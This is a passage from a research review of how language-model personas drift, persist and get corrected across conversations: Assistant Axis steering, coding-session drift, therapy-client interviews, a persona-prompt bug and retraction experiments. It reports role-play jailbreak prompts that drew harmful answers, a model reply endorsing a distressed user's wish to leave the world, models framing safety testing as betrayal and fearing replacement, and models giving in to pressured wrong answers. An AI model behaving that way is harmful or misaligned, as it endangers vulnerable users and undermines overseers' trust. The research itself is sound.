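5. They subtracted the average role vector from the model's own vector.

The direction a is d − (1/n) Σ r_i, where d is the default Assistant's vector and r_i is the vector of the i-th of n fully played roles. The position of any later reply is the component of its activations along a.

With invented vectors of two numbers instead of thousands, suppose the Assistant is at (5, 2) and three roles are at (1, 3), (−1, 1) and (0, 2). The roles average (0, 2), so the axis from that average to the Assistant is (5, 0). The second number drops out because it is 2 for both the Assistant and the average role. A reply at (4, 2) has position 4 on the axis, close to the Assistant's 5, and a reply at (1, 6) has position 1, far from it.

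To check whether the axis was an artifact of the subtraction, Lu and colleagues also looked for the direction along which the role vectors differ most from one another, without using the Assistant. At the middle layer, this direction's cosine similarity to the axis was above 0.71 in all three models, whereas unrelated directions in a space this large have a similarity close to 0.

To test whether the axis controls the persona or only correlates with it, Lu and colleagues added multiples of the axis to the activations while the model wrote. When Qwen was prompted to be an economist and asked where it came from, it normally replied that Alibaba had developed it. Steered away from the Assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo. With stronger steering, the models tended to write in a theatrical, mystical style. To test steering towards the Assistant, the researchers used 1,100 prompts that ask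 a model to play a character willing to do harm. Without steering, these prompts drew harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the researchers asked the questions without the character. Steering towards the Assistant cut the rate substantially, and in most cases the model still answered but turned to something harmless.

### Coding, writing, therapy and philosophy

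Lu and colleagues then measured how ordinary subjects affect a model with no assigned persona. Other models played the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four domains. The replies drifted slightly but stayed in the Assistant's range in coding and writing conversations. They moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI and self-awareness. The pattern held for all three models tested and with each of the three models that played the user.

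Conversations in the four domains had the same maximum length, so length cannot explain why therapy and coding ended up so far apart. But the domains differ in what the user wants done and how the user talks, as well as in subject. Each conversation also stayed on one subject, so these results show which subjects bring out another character, but not what happens when someone changes the subject halfway.

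In a second analysis, the researchers converted about 15,000 user messages into embeddings and used each one to try to predict the position of the next reply. The message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. This suggests that each message largely sets the position afresh. If each emotional message pushed the model a step further from wherever it already was, the messages should have predicted the movement well. If messages do set the position afresh, a persona depends on the current subject and should change as soon as the subject does.

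That conclusion needs a caveat, since messages in a therapy conversation resemble one another. Part of the 53% to 77% may come from recognising which kind of conversation a message belongs to, and the history would still have an influence if the kind of conversation stayed the same.

Bounded tasks, technical questions, editing requests and practical how-to questions kept the model near the Assistant. Demands that it reflect on its own nature, requests for a particular authorial voice, and disclosures of distress moved it away. Both kinds of message appear in a conversation where Lu and colleagues told Qwen, in the first user message, to be an information broker who helps with insider trading. Questions about the broker's background moved Qwen further from the Assistant. Requests for explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research, brought it back. After enough of these requests,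 Qwen was in the Assistant's normal range, and in half of the reruns it refused a question about getting a fake passport, although it had consistently answered unethical questions earlier.

So the practical questions weakened the persona, and didn't just give the broker no chance to act in character. The fake passport was a perfect chance, but the model behaved like the Assistant half the time. However, this was one conversation, and the explanations also made it longer and added more Assistant-like replies to the context, which may have weakened the persona too.

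A role carries over quite well through a single change of subject. In one experiment, each model was given one of the 275 roles in a system prompt, answered a question unrelated to the role, and then received a harmful one. The further its first reply was from the Assistant, the more often it tended to give a harmful answer to the second question (a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52). The particular role mattered too, since *demon* gave more harmful answers than *angel* even though the two were about equally far from the Assistant.

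One more experiment tested whether the drift itself causes bad behaviour. The researchers set a minimum position τ, and whenever a reply's activations fell below it, they added just enough of the axis to bring the position back up:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation vector, v is the axis scaled to length 1 and ⟨h, v⟩ is the position. If the position is 1 and τ is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and the position becomes 3. If the position is already 4, nothing changes. In one replayed conversation, a distressed user said they wanted to leave the world behind, and the original Llama's reply endorsed this. With the same user messages and the limit in place, the reply identified the signs of distress and suggested contact with other people. The subject was the same both times, so the difference came from the model's position on the axis.

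### Personal questions after hours of programming

Lu and colleagues found that coding kept the models they studied close to the Assistant, while Ding and colleagues found that long programming sessions made models less guarded about themselves. These results are compatible because Lu and colleagues measured replies about code, whereas Ding and colleagues interrupted the coding with a personal question and scored the answer.

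Twenty-nine people donated 57 sessions, each with 28 to 2,484 user turns. The researchers copied a session at a chosen point, asked the copy one question and then discarded it, so that no question could affect a later one. The 25 questions covered identity, experience, preferences, the relationship with the user, and the model's view of itself as a programmer. Before each question, the researchers included a sentence saying that the context was changing and the question was unrelated. A judge model scored the answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully Assistant-like). For comparison, the researchers asked the same model the same question after meaningless filler text with the same length and turn structure. The drift gap is the score after filler minus the score after the real session.

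Ding and colleagues compared 23 models using one session of 1,242 user turns and the five questions about programming. The gap was at least 0.30 for 17 of the models. The table shows six of the 23.

| Model | After filler | After the coding session | Drift gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | +0.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.38 | 1.67 | +0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 2.37 | 2.08 | +0.28 |
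| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |
| Command R7B | 2.35 | 2.50 | −0.15 |

A gap near zero can mean that a model was guarded in both conditions, as Llama was, or that it named favourites in both, as Opus 4.1 did. In Opus 4.1's case, the session had little caution left to remove. All 23 models were continuing a transcript that a Claude model had written, and for most of them the earlier "assistant" messages were in another model's voice. Some of the gap may come from imitating that voice, much as demonstrations can carry a trait to unrelated questions.

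The drift also affected only part of the persona. Among six models that drifted, the average gap was 0.63 for questions about the relationship with the user and 0.61 for programming questions, but only 0.09 for questions such as "Are you a person?" On plain facts such as 7 times 8, the gap was zero for 21 of 22 models. The models still presented themselves as AIs, and the main change was that they less often denied having preferences.

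Announcing the change of subject did not bring that habit back. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.92 after the session when the researchers removed the announcement, and 0.66 when they kept it. After filler, also without the announcement, it scored 2.10. Calling the question unrelated therefore made the model slightly less guarded, if it had any effect.

### Early drift, summaries and one reminder

Ding and colleagues asked the programming questions at eight points in the first 1,500 agent steps, where a step is one action by the model, such as running a command. Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after one step, Haiku 4.5 reached 0.64 by step five, and Sonnet 4.6 went from almost no gap after five steps to 0.68 after 25. Opus 4.1 stayed close to zero throughout. Across all 57 sessions, tested with Claude Sonnet 5, the gap was present at the first checkpoint and shrank slightly afterwards, whereas it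 should have kept growing if long sessions gradually weakened the Assistant persona.

Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects produced almost the same drift as the real session, but content-free text did not. Plausibly, any kind of working material prompts the model to act like a colleague, and the effect is complete after a few exchanges.

Coding software regularly compacts a conversation, replacing the older part with a summary. If the drift depended on the exact words of the early conversation, compaction should reduce it. Across 169 compactions, the gap changed by −0.03 on average (95% interval −0.074 to +0.019). The researchers had decided in advance to treat any change within 0.08 of zero as no effect. That margin is wide for this model, whose average gap was 0.165, so compaction might still remove almost half of a small drift. In the long session, where four Claude models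 had larger gaps on average, the gap rose after a compaction about as often as it fell.

The measured size of the drift depends on the judge. Sonnet 5's average gap ranged from −0.116 to +0.166 across five judges from different model families, with a combined estimate of 0.037. The ranking of models varied less, and all five judges found more drift in Claude Haiku and GPT-5.5 than in Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. In tests of newer models in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the largest gap of all at 1.20, Claude Fable 5.1 had 0.16, and GPT-6 had 0.01, measured at fewer points.

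Ding and colleagues also inserted exchanges in the same format but unrelated to identity, to find out why their short reminder exchange restores the Assistant. The table gives Sonnet 5's average scores across ten sessions.

| Inserted before the questions | Average score (0–3) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.54 |
| A request for terse note headings | 1.90 |
| A request for bare unit conversions | 2.00 |
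| A request for short numbered lists | 2.16 |
| The identity reminder with an example command | 2.91 |
| The reminder's instructions stated twice, without the example | 2.99 |

The unrelated exchanges produced between a quarter and almost half of the improvement, so any crisp, formal exchange partly resets the model's manner. The rest came from the reminder's wording. But the reminder includes a statement that the model has no aesthetic preferences, and the model is then asked for its favourite language, so a high score may show only that it followed a recent instruction. The reminder also raised the scores of models that had hardly drifted, as one would expect if it acted as a new instruction rather than by reversing drift.

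Ding and colleagues also added the Assistant Axis to the activations of Qwen 3 32B, which had drifted in all 57 sessions. This moved the model's position back towards the Assistant, but its answers did not become more Assistant-like, and the judged score fell slightly. Ding and colleagues steered at only one layer and with a few strengths, so this does not overturn the steering results of Lu and colleagues. But the result suggests that having opinions about Python and claiming to be born in São Paulo depart from the Assistant in different ways, and that the axis controls the second better than the first.

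### A sum and a fairy tale in the middle of therapy

In Lu and colleagues' therapy conversations, the user was in distress. *When AI Takes the Couch* (Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues, 2026) reversed the roles and interviewed ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as therapy clients. The models described their training as a chaotic childhood and safety testing as betrayal. Claude repeatedly declined the role. The researchers then ran 525 sessions in four experiments and counted eleven recurring themes, or "motifs", including shame, fear of replacement and pressure from evaluators.

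In one experiment, the interviewer's manner, even in a short introduction, could make an anxious persona appear or disappear while the subject and questions stayed the same. All 100 sessions used the same open questions and ended with the GAD-7, an anxiety questionnaire scored from 0 to 21, on which 10 or more counts as moderate anxiety in people. The average score was 13.1 after a warm, supportive introduction and 14.0 when the interviewer asked the model to restate each answer in more balanced terms, as a cognitive therapist might. It was 0.04 after a neutral introduction and zero when the introduction invited the model to say so if talk of feelings would be misleading. The models recognised the questionnaire in every session.

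Three of the experiments, with 400 sessions in total, also changed the subject outright. They followed the interview questions with a sum about a train's average speed and a request to summarise *Cinderella* in five points. The figures from these experiments are easy to mix up because they measure different things.

| Figure | Where it comes from | What it compares or counts |
|---|---|---|
| 85.9% | All three experiments | Answers to the sum and the summary that fully did the task |
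| 0% to 61.3% | All three, by model and experiment | Sessions in which at least one of those two answers contained a motif |
| 75.2% | The experiment on conversation history | Motifs in the next interview answer, in fresh chats relative to one continuous chat |
| 96.4% | The same experiment | Motifs over the whole session, fresh chats relative to one continuous chat |
| g = 0.29 | The experiment on corrections | Motifs after a correction relative to no interruption, with the transcript still visible |

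Only the first two rows concern behaviour on the new subject. The models mostly did the sums and told the story, but in some groups the client persona leaked into the answers in more than half of the sessions. These rows cover 800 answers, 200 of them from chats where a single question followed the introduction, so some of the leakage came from the introduction rather than an established conversation. A summary of *Cinderella* might also mention shame or harsh treatment without the model describing itself.

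The question after the detour asked the model to return to the earlier conversation and name its recurring themes. The model produced 75.2% as many motifs in the fresh chats as in the continuous ones, even though the fresh chats had no earlier conversation to return to. The 75.2% is therefore not the share of the persona that survived the detour. The first answers also averaged 2.33 motifs in both conditions, so most of the persona came from the introduction and the questions. A continuous conversation then strengthened it, since motifs became more frequent from one question to the next with the history present and less frequent without it.

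In the correction experiment, the interviewer interrupted after the fifth question with an "authoritative" summary saying that the model sees its operation as technical, without shame, fear or a sense of punishment. The model went on using the motifs about as often as before. The increase was small (g = 0.29 standard deviations, interval −0.27 to 0.85) and could easily be chance. The correction named the themes it denied, which may have led the model to keep using them.

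Another group was told to answer the remaining questions as if it could not see the earlier turns, which were still in the context. Motifs fell by 0.67 per answer between the first five questions and the next five, but the total for the session was not clearly lower than in uninterrupted sessions. Neither intervention changed the subject. The therapist kept asking about pressure, failure and the future, and each question was another occasion for the persona to appear.

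### Noticing that the subject has changed

A model can treat a subject as new only if it detects the change. In *Beyond Continuity*, Sinha, Steck and colleagues (2026) tested this in ten models by joining the openings of unrelated conversations. At each user message, the model had to say whether the user was continuing the current topic or had moved to another, and list the earlier turns that still mattered. After a real switch the correct list is empty, and the over-carry rate is the share of switches at which the model listed any earlier turns.

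The table shows results for unannounced switches in conversations built from questions about factual topics. Detection is an F1 score, which combines the share of switches the model caught with the share of its detections that were correct. A perfect score is 1.

| Model | Detection of switches | Over-carry rate |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.97 | 0.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.94 | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.2% |
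| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | 44.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.62 | 88.2% |
| Phi-4 | 0.37 | 0.2% |

Detecting a topic switch and disregarding the old material are separate abilities. On a second dataset, of casual chats between people with assigned personas, GPT-4o-mini was the best model at detecting switches without a cue (0.81), but it listed old turns as relevant at every switch. Every model detected switches better when a phrase announced them. Most models got worse at detecting switches later in the conversation, though the decline was less steep for models that reason before answering.

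These models date from 2024 and 2025, and they were asked to sort messages, which is a different task from replying to them. The benchmark also treats everything before a switch as stale. That suits a shortbread recipe, but an instruction to speak as a tutor should still apply after the subject changes. To keep a persona across subjects, a model has to drop the old subject and keep the instruction. A model that carries everything forward would pass a persona test only because it drops nothing, and one that resets cleanly could lose a persona the user set earlier. Sinha and colleagues did not measure traits, so nobody knows whether models that detect switches well keep their personas better.

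### Where conversations between models settle

When two models talk to each other, no user chooses the subject, and the conversation can move towards whatever suits the models' own manner. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) describes the best-known case, which Anthropic reported in 2025. In more than 90% of conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4, the models moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbolic, almost wordless exchanges. Philosophy about AI was one of the subjects that moved models away from the Assistant in the experiments of Lu and colleagues, so the persona and the subject may reinforce each other in these conversations.

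Ko and Geiping instead kept each conversation on one subject. They ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, between copies of one model or between different models. System prompts told one side to support a claim and the other to oppose it. They converted every reply into an embedding and subtracted the average embedding for its topic, which leaves what is characteristic of the speaker. When copies of one model debated each other, the debates of different models started close together in the embedding space and then separated, with each model ending in its own region. This also happened when both sides had the neutral role of discussant, and three repeated runs of selected debates ended in similar places.

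Their numerical test of separation is weaker than it looks. For each model they divided the average squared distance to the nearest other model's final replies by the spread W of its own, and took a result above 1 as evidence of a separate region. But the average squared distance between two groups of points always equals

W_A + W_B + ‖μ_A − μ_B‖²

where μ is a group's centre. Divided by W_A, that can never be less than 1, and two groups with equal spread and the same centre would score 2. The reported scores run from 1.50 to 4.08, and four of the eight are below 2. The repeated runs and the scores for manner are better evidence. A judge model found that Claude Haiku 4.5 commented on the conversation itself far more than any other model, while Grok 4.1 agreed least with its partner.

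Models also shifted towards their conversation partners, some more than others. Each model's baseline was where it ended up after talking with a copy of itself, and the researchers measured how far it moved from its own baseline towards its partner's. On average, Claude Haiku moved 27% of the way and GPT-4.1 nano 67%. Claude Haiku's partners picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation.

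Prompts assigned the models their stances, and how well those stances held varied by model. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move towards neutrality whichever side they were assigned. Some GPT models told to oppose a claim came to support it. Grok kept its supportive stance throughout. These results are self-reports, because the models rated their own stance after each turn. Even without a change of subject, a partner's arguments and the model's own leanings were enough to weaken or reverse a stance that was still in the system prompt.

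### What changed besides the subject

Most of these experiments changed the task or the length together with the subject, or compared subjects without ever switching from one to another.

| Experiment | What differed between conditions | Was it the subject alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, named situations | One description in the prompt | Yes, but only for self-reports |
| Lu and colleagues, role followed by two questions | The role, with the same questions for all | The subject changed for everyone, with no added length |
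| Lu and colleagues, four domains | Subject, task and the user's manner | No, though the maximum length was equal |
| Lu and colleagues, information broker | Subject, task and length | No |
| Ding and colleagues, real session or filler | The earlier content, at equal length | No, because the work differed too |
| Khadangi and colleagues, sum and fairy tale | Subject and task | No, and every session included the detour |
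| Sinha and colleagues, joined conversations | The point at which the subject changed | No, because length changed with it |
| Ko and Geiping, debate topics | The topic, with the same task and length | Yes, but without a switch during the debate |

Khadangi and colleagues come closest to testing the tutor who goes back to algebra. They set up a persona in an interview, change the subject for two questions, a sum and a fairy tale, and then return to the interview. But they had no group that skipped the detour and went straight from the tenth interview question to the last one. If that group had produced clearly more motifs than the others, the detour would have weakened the persona, whereas if it had produced no more, the detour would only have given the persona no occasion to show.

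## What remains after the prompt is withdrawn or corrected

People often take back a trait they set earlier. An operator deletes a persona from its system prompt, a user admits that an earlier claim was wrong, or someone assigns a new character halfway through a chat. Most chat software keeps the replies the model wrote under the old instruction, and these can still act as examples of the trait after people stop asking for it.

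### How strongly models copy their own replies

Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, looked for this copying in attention weights. They measured how much attention models paid to the system prompt, the user's messages and their own earlier replies during step-by-step tasks, such as navigating a maze. As the context grew, the share of attention on the model's own replies rose, the share on the user's messages stayed about the same, and the share on the system prompt shrank.

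The model also attended unusually strongly to tokens at similar positions in its earlier replies. When it wrote the tenth token of a reply, for example, it attended more to tokens near the tenth position of those replies, as one would expect if it used them as a template. Wan and colleagues call this tendency conversational inertia.

They then cut the history to see whether models did better with fewer of their own replies to copy. The table gives average scores over eight tasks. The last column shows scores when the software cut the history back to the latest round whenever it reached twelve rounds.

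| Model | Full history | Latest six rounds only | History cut back at twelve rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 71.1 |

All three models scored lowest on average with the full history, although GPT-4o-mini did better with it on two of the eight tasks. These scores measure task success, not traits, and a shorter context may help for reasons unrelated to copying. A training experiment gives more direct evidence. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to prefer actions it had chosen with a short history over those chosen with a long one. Position-matched attention fell by about 11%, and the score in the last column rose to 72.5.

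*Breaking Contextual Inertia* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models hold on to good replies more than bad ones. In the test conversations, the user either revealed the conditions of a problem one at a time or stated some of them wrongly and then corrected them. GPT-4o rated how closely the model's final answer resembled the reply before it. It rated most pairs as strongly similar, and the distribution of ratings was much the same whether the final answer was right or wrong.

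Chen and colleagues also looked at failures on problems that the model usually solved when it received all the information at once. GPT-4o attributed 70% to 90% of these failures to earlier replies that were wrong or misleading. Both results are rough, because two replies to the same problem will resemble each other anyway and only GPT-4o classified the failures.

Simhi and colleagues found that the latest reply had by far the most influence on the next. But neighbouring questions in their main conversations were similar, so a model could refuse twice in a row simply because both questions were dangerous. In a stricter test on Llama 3.1 8B, they compared answers to the same question after a reply that had shown the behaviour and after one that had not.

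The table adds the probability that the model repeats the behaviour after showing it to the probability that it avoids the behaviour after not showing it. The sum is 1 if the previous reply makes no difference and 2 if the model always does the same as before. Each behaviour has two sets of questions.

| Behaviour | Similar questions in a row, average of three models | Same question, different previous reply, Llama 3.1 8B |
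|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1.57 and 1.59 | 1.17 and 1.05 |
| Flattery | 1.33 and 1.14 | 1.20 and 1.13 |
| Factual errors | 1.13 and 1.12 | 1.03 and 1.03 |

Much of the carryover in refusals seems to have come from the questions. The columns are not fully comparable, because the second covers only one model and only questions it had answered both ways. Still, a single earlier reply appears to have a real but modest effect, and strong carryover probably requires several replies that agree. The researchers tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 only with similar questions, without the refusal sets, and these models gave sums between 0.99 and 1.40.

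The same copying occurs in ordinary use. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) had four models continue real conversations with a trimmed history. Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often matched or beat the full history, according to GPT-5 as judge, and the new replies were about 25% shorter because the models stopped repeating old material. In one conversation, the user asked for code that grouped data with a method called UMAP, then asked for t-SNE instead. With the old code in view, the model carried a UMAP setting into the t-SNE code and introduced a bug, even though the user had withdrawn the UMAP request. The new code was correct when the model couldn't see the old code.

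### What the earlier replies carry

A transcript might preserve a persona because the model reads the old replies and infers who is speaking. It might also preserve the persona more directly, through the keys and values that the network stores for each token, which reflect the persona that was active when they were computed.

Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, edited these stored numbers without changing the text. They gave Qwen 3 32B a conversation in which the model had gradually come to claim that it was conscious. At sixteen layers, they shifted the stored keys and values about 15% along the Assistant Axis, towards the default Assistant, but only for tokens the model had written. They then asked "who are you?" ten times. Every time, the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" and the edited model called itself a language model. A judge also scored answers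 to twelve further questions from 0 (fully the Assistant) to 9 (fully the conscious character), and the edit lowered the average from 5.5 to 2.1.

In a companion test, the researchers tracked the model's position on the axis while it read the user's messages. The position was nearly the same whether or not they had kept its replies near the Assistant. The persona therefore seems to be active only while the model writes, and the model recovers it in the next reply partly from stored traces of its earlier replies.

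These results come from one model and one conversation, and Beckmann and Butlin call them preliminary. Pushing the stored numbers towards the Assistant might also make any reply more Assistant-like. The edit shows that past replies can carry a persona through this channel, but not how much of the persona they normally carry.

### An agent that lost its persona prompt

The most direct test of a persona without its prompt began with an accident in February 2026, when Paul, an always-on personal agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, stopped behaving as Paul. Its user had greeted it on the chat service Discord after a series of "heartbeats", which are scheduled automatic prompts to check for anything needing attention. The agent spoke of Paul as someone else and said it couldn't send messages on Discord. The user replied "I'm reading you on Discord, mate", and the next answer sounded like Paul again.

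In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro reconstructed the incident and traced it to the software around the model, which sent the persona text with the command that opened a session but not with the commands that resumed one. In a two-turn test, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters to 27,478 between the turns, while all 21 messages of history stayed in place. The model could still read everything Paul had said, but its system prompt no longer included the persona. Fraile Navarro had first suspected that the heartbeats had gradually displaced the persona, but 46 tests with the persona prompt in place, including a word-for-word replay of the original conversation, produced no failure.

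Fraile Navarro tested the fault in an experiment with two groups of sessions. The software sent the persona on every turn in one group and only on the first turn in the other. Each session received 1, 3, 7 or 15 heartbeats and then the user's original greeting. A session failed if the agent answered a human with the heartbeat's acknowledgement code, did not recognise the channel it was on, or treated Paul as someone else. Follow-up experiments changed the history or put the persona prompt back.

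| Before the test message | Persona prompt at the test message | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 15 heartbeats | Present | 0 of 20 sessions failed |
| 1 to 15 heartbeats | Absent | 37 of 40 sessions failed |
| A human exchange rich in the persona | Absent | 0 of 20 agents treated Paul as someone else |
| Heartbeats | Restored for the test message | 10 of 10 sessions rescued |

Without the persona prompt, all ten sessions failed after one heartbeat and all ten failed after fifteen, but the form of the failure changed. After one heartbeat, half the agents replied with only the acknowledgement code. None did so after fifteen, when they were more likely to explain that the message was meant for somebody else.

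The third row is the evidence that a persona can persist after its prompt is gone. Paul's earlier replies kept the persona going, but when a single heartbeat replaced them, eight of ten agents treated Paul as someone else. This fits the Bayesian account, in which replies in character are evidence for the persona and routine acknowledgements are not. But the two histories differ in both who sent the messages and what they contained, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered. It also did not measure how many more turns the persona could have lasted with Paul's earlier replies in the history.

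Removing the persona also left the agents with the shorter system prompt from the software that ran them, and under it the model identified as Claude. The agents were therefore still reading instructions written for another identity, in the position the model gives priority. A persona might last longer if an operator withdrew it without leaving such a replacement.

In five sessions, Fraile Navarro supplied the persona, left it out on the next turn and then supplied it again. All five agents immediately went from speaking about Paul back to speaking as Paul. A persona that returns in full when its prompt returns is local by the definition used here. Repeating the persona restored much less in simulated students with ADHD, perhaps because their history contained a dozen rounds of milder behaviour, while Paul's contained a few brief acknowledgements.

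### Normal conversation under another identity

In the original incident, the user's contradiction seemed to bring Paul back. In the experiments, the same contradiction restored ordinary conversation in only 13 of 37 failed sessions. Many of the other agents treated the correction as another message between the user and Paul that did not concern them.

Most of the agents that recovered did not return to the Paul persona. After they had resumed normal conversation, Fraile Navarro asked, "who am I talking to right now?" Only 1 of 18 recovered agents answered as the persona, compared with 17 of 17 agents that had the persona prompt throughout. A typical recovered agent said it was Claude, while a typical agent in the other group said it was Paul, running on Opus 4.5.

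These two counts use a coding scheme that Fraile Navarro devised after the planned one caused disagreement because many agents mentioned both names. The planned scheme gave 0 of 18 against 15 of 17, so the new rules did not create the gap. In another test, the greeting left out the name Paul. None of the ten agents without the persona prompt showed any visible problem, but all ten identified themselves as Claude when asked, so the name had revealed the change without causing it. This also limits the result for the rich human exchange, which counts visible failures rather than answers to a direct question about identity.

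The ADHD personas showed the opposite pattern, and their self-descriptions outlasted their behaviour. Their persona prompt stayed in the context throughout, whereas Paul's was missing. A model's self-description seems to follow the system prompt, while its manner depends more on the recent conversation. An operator who checks a persona only by asking about it, or only by watching how it talks, could be misled.

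These results come from one model and one software setup, with 5 to 20 sessions in most conditions. The differences between 0 of 20 and 37 of 40, and between 1 of 18 and 17 of 17, are far too large to be due to chance, but other models may depend less on the system prompt. The heartbeats in the tests also came in quick succession, whereas a real agent receives them over hours or days.

### Wrong answers that outlast a retraction

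A model's stance can also persist after the person who induced it gives it up. Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, tested this with seven open-weight models of up to 14 billion parameters. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, and MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. Each model answered 500 questions from each test, giving fourteen model-test pairs.

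For every question, the experimenter picked one wrong answer in advance. The simulated user suggested it mildly, then said they were fairly sure of it, then insisted on it, and the model answered after each message. Finally, the user asked the model to ignore all this and answer from factual knowledge. Shnaidman read off the probability that the model gave to each option and computed the hysteresis gap:

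Δ = p_after(w) − p_clean(w)

Here w is the wrong answer the user pushed, p_after is its probability after the attempted recovery, and p_clean is its probability when the model sees the question with no earlier dialogue. The term hysteresis comes from physics, where it means that a system's state depends on its history as well as on present conditions. A gap of zero means that the wrong answer is no more probable after the attempted recovery than it was without the earlier dialogue.

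The gap is the numerator of retention. The last column of the table divides it by the original effect, using Shnaidman's averages.

| Model and test | Clean | After pressure | After the request to ignore it | Gap | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, TruthfulQA | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MMLU-Pro | 0.09 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 76% |
| Mistral-7B, TruthfulQA | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 34% |
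| Mistral-7B, MMLU-Pro | 0.09 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MMLU-Pro | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 31% |

Across all fourteen pairs, the average probability of the wrong answer rose from 0.10 to about 0.85 under pressure and fell to 0.40 afterwards, so about two-fifths of the effect remained. Much more of the effect remained on MMLU-Pro, the harder test, than on TruthfulQA. Four of the seven models recovered almost completely on TruthfulQA but still had gaps of 0.18 to 0.27 on MMLU-Pro. Those models had presumably learned the answers to many of the TruthfulQA questions, which helped them recover once the user stopped pushing.

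### Correcting the history and removing it

Shnaidman then compared ways of undoing the pressure. A pair counted as restored only if it met five conditions, including a gap within 0.025 of zero and accuracy no more than one percentage point below the clean level.

| What followed the pressure | What the model could still see | Pairs restored |
|---|---|---|
| A request to ignore the earlier preference | Everything | 2 of 14 |
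| The user says the claim was wrong | Everything | 2 of 14 |
| A system message tells the model to disregard unsupported claims | Everything | 2 of 14 |
| An instruction to check the answer before giving it | Everything | 3 of 14 |
| A neutral summary replaces the dialogue | The summary | 11 of 14 |
| A restatement of the task, with user claims excluded | The restatement | 12 of 14 |
| Deletion of the dialogue | The question alone | 14 of 14 |
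| Deletion, followed by the request to ignore earlier preferences | The request and the question | 14 of 14 |

The strict conditions make the instructions look less useful than they were. After being told to ignore the dialogue, Qwen2.5-14B lost 96% of the effect on TruthfulQA, but its gap of 0.037 was still too large to count as restored. Simply deleting the dialogue had to succeed, because the prompt left behind has the same wording as the clean one, so Shnaidman treats deletion as an upper bound. The useful comparison is the difference between telling a model to disregard the dialogue and removing it.

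In five pairs with large gaps, removing just the most insistent of the three messages pressuring the model reduced the average gap only from 0.46 to 0.41. When only the first, mild suggestion and the model's answer to it remained, the gap was still 0.28, about 60% of its original size. It reached zero only when all three messages were removed.

In a control, a neutral dialogue of the same length left no gap (−0.007), so length was not responsible. Real pressure left a gap of 0.303, compared with 0.165 after a single neutral mention of the wrong answer and 0.072 after a mention that labelled it incorrect. When Shnaidman reshuffled the option letters for the smallest Qwen model, the model's choices followed the text of the pushed answer to its new letter, and it chose the old letter about as often as chance would predict, so the effect was tied to the answer's content and not just its letter.

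The model's own answers may explain part of the difference between the pressure and mention conditions. Under pressure, the model had usually given the wrong answer itself, whereas in the other controls it had only promised to rely on factual knowledge. But the user had also pushed much harder, and Shnaidman notes that the experiment cannot separate the effect of this pressure from the model's consistency with itself. A condition used by Huang and colleagues, which keeps the user's messages but replaces each of the model's replies with a placeholder, would help separate the two.

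Strong enough contrary text can overcome the effect that remains. When Shnaidman kept the whole conversation history and added a passage of trusted evidence, accuracy rose from 36.8% to 92.9%, and the share of questions on which the model chose the answer it had been pushed toward fell from 41.2% to 4.3%. The evidence came from the test's own reference answers, which a deployed system would not have.

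Other studies also found that labelling a mistake does little to reduce its influence. *Contextual Drag* (2026) found that a wrong solution in the context pulls a model towards similar mistakes even when the solution is marked as wrong, and that neither fine-tuning nor cleaning up the context fully restored performance. In therapy-style interviews, an "authoritative" correction likewise did not weaken the anxious-client persona.

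*Lost with a Map* (2026) measures how long superseded text keeps influencing a model. In eight models, the first mention of a value still had a measurable effect four turns after the conversation had replaced that value. In four of them, its effect at that point was stronger than that of the message that had introduced the new value. The models did not necessarily answer with the old value, because the measurement covers only those two mentions, and a model can also pick up the new value from later text.

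### Switching to the opposite personality

Replacing a persona, unlike withdrawing it, adds a new instruction that competes with the old material. Jia, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Complex Behaviors*, tested this on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images as well as text. They prompted it to be high or low on one of the Big Five traits, held one round of dialogue, then prompted it to be the opposite. A questionnaire scored each trait from 1 to 5.

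The second personality took effect, but generally more weakly than it did alone. Without any personality prompt, the model scored 4.0 on openness. A prompt for low openness lowered the score to 1.0. The same prompt after a round of high openness lowered it only to 2.3, so the new personality had about 57% of its usual effect.

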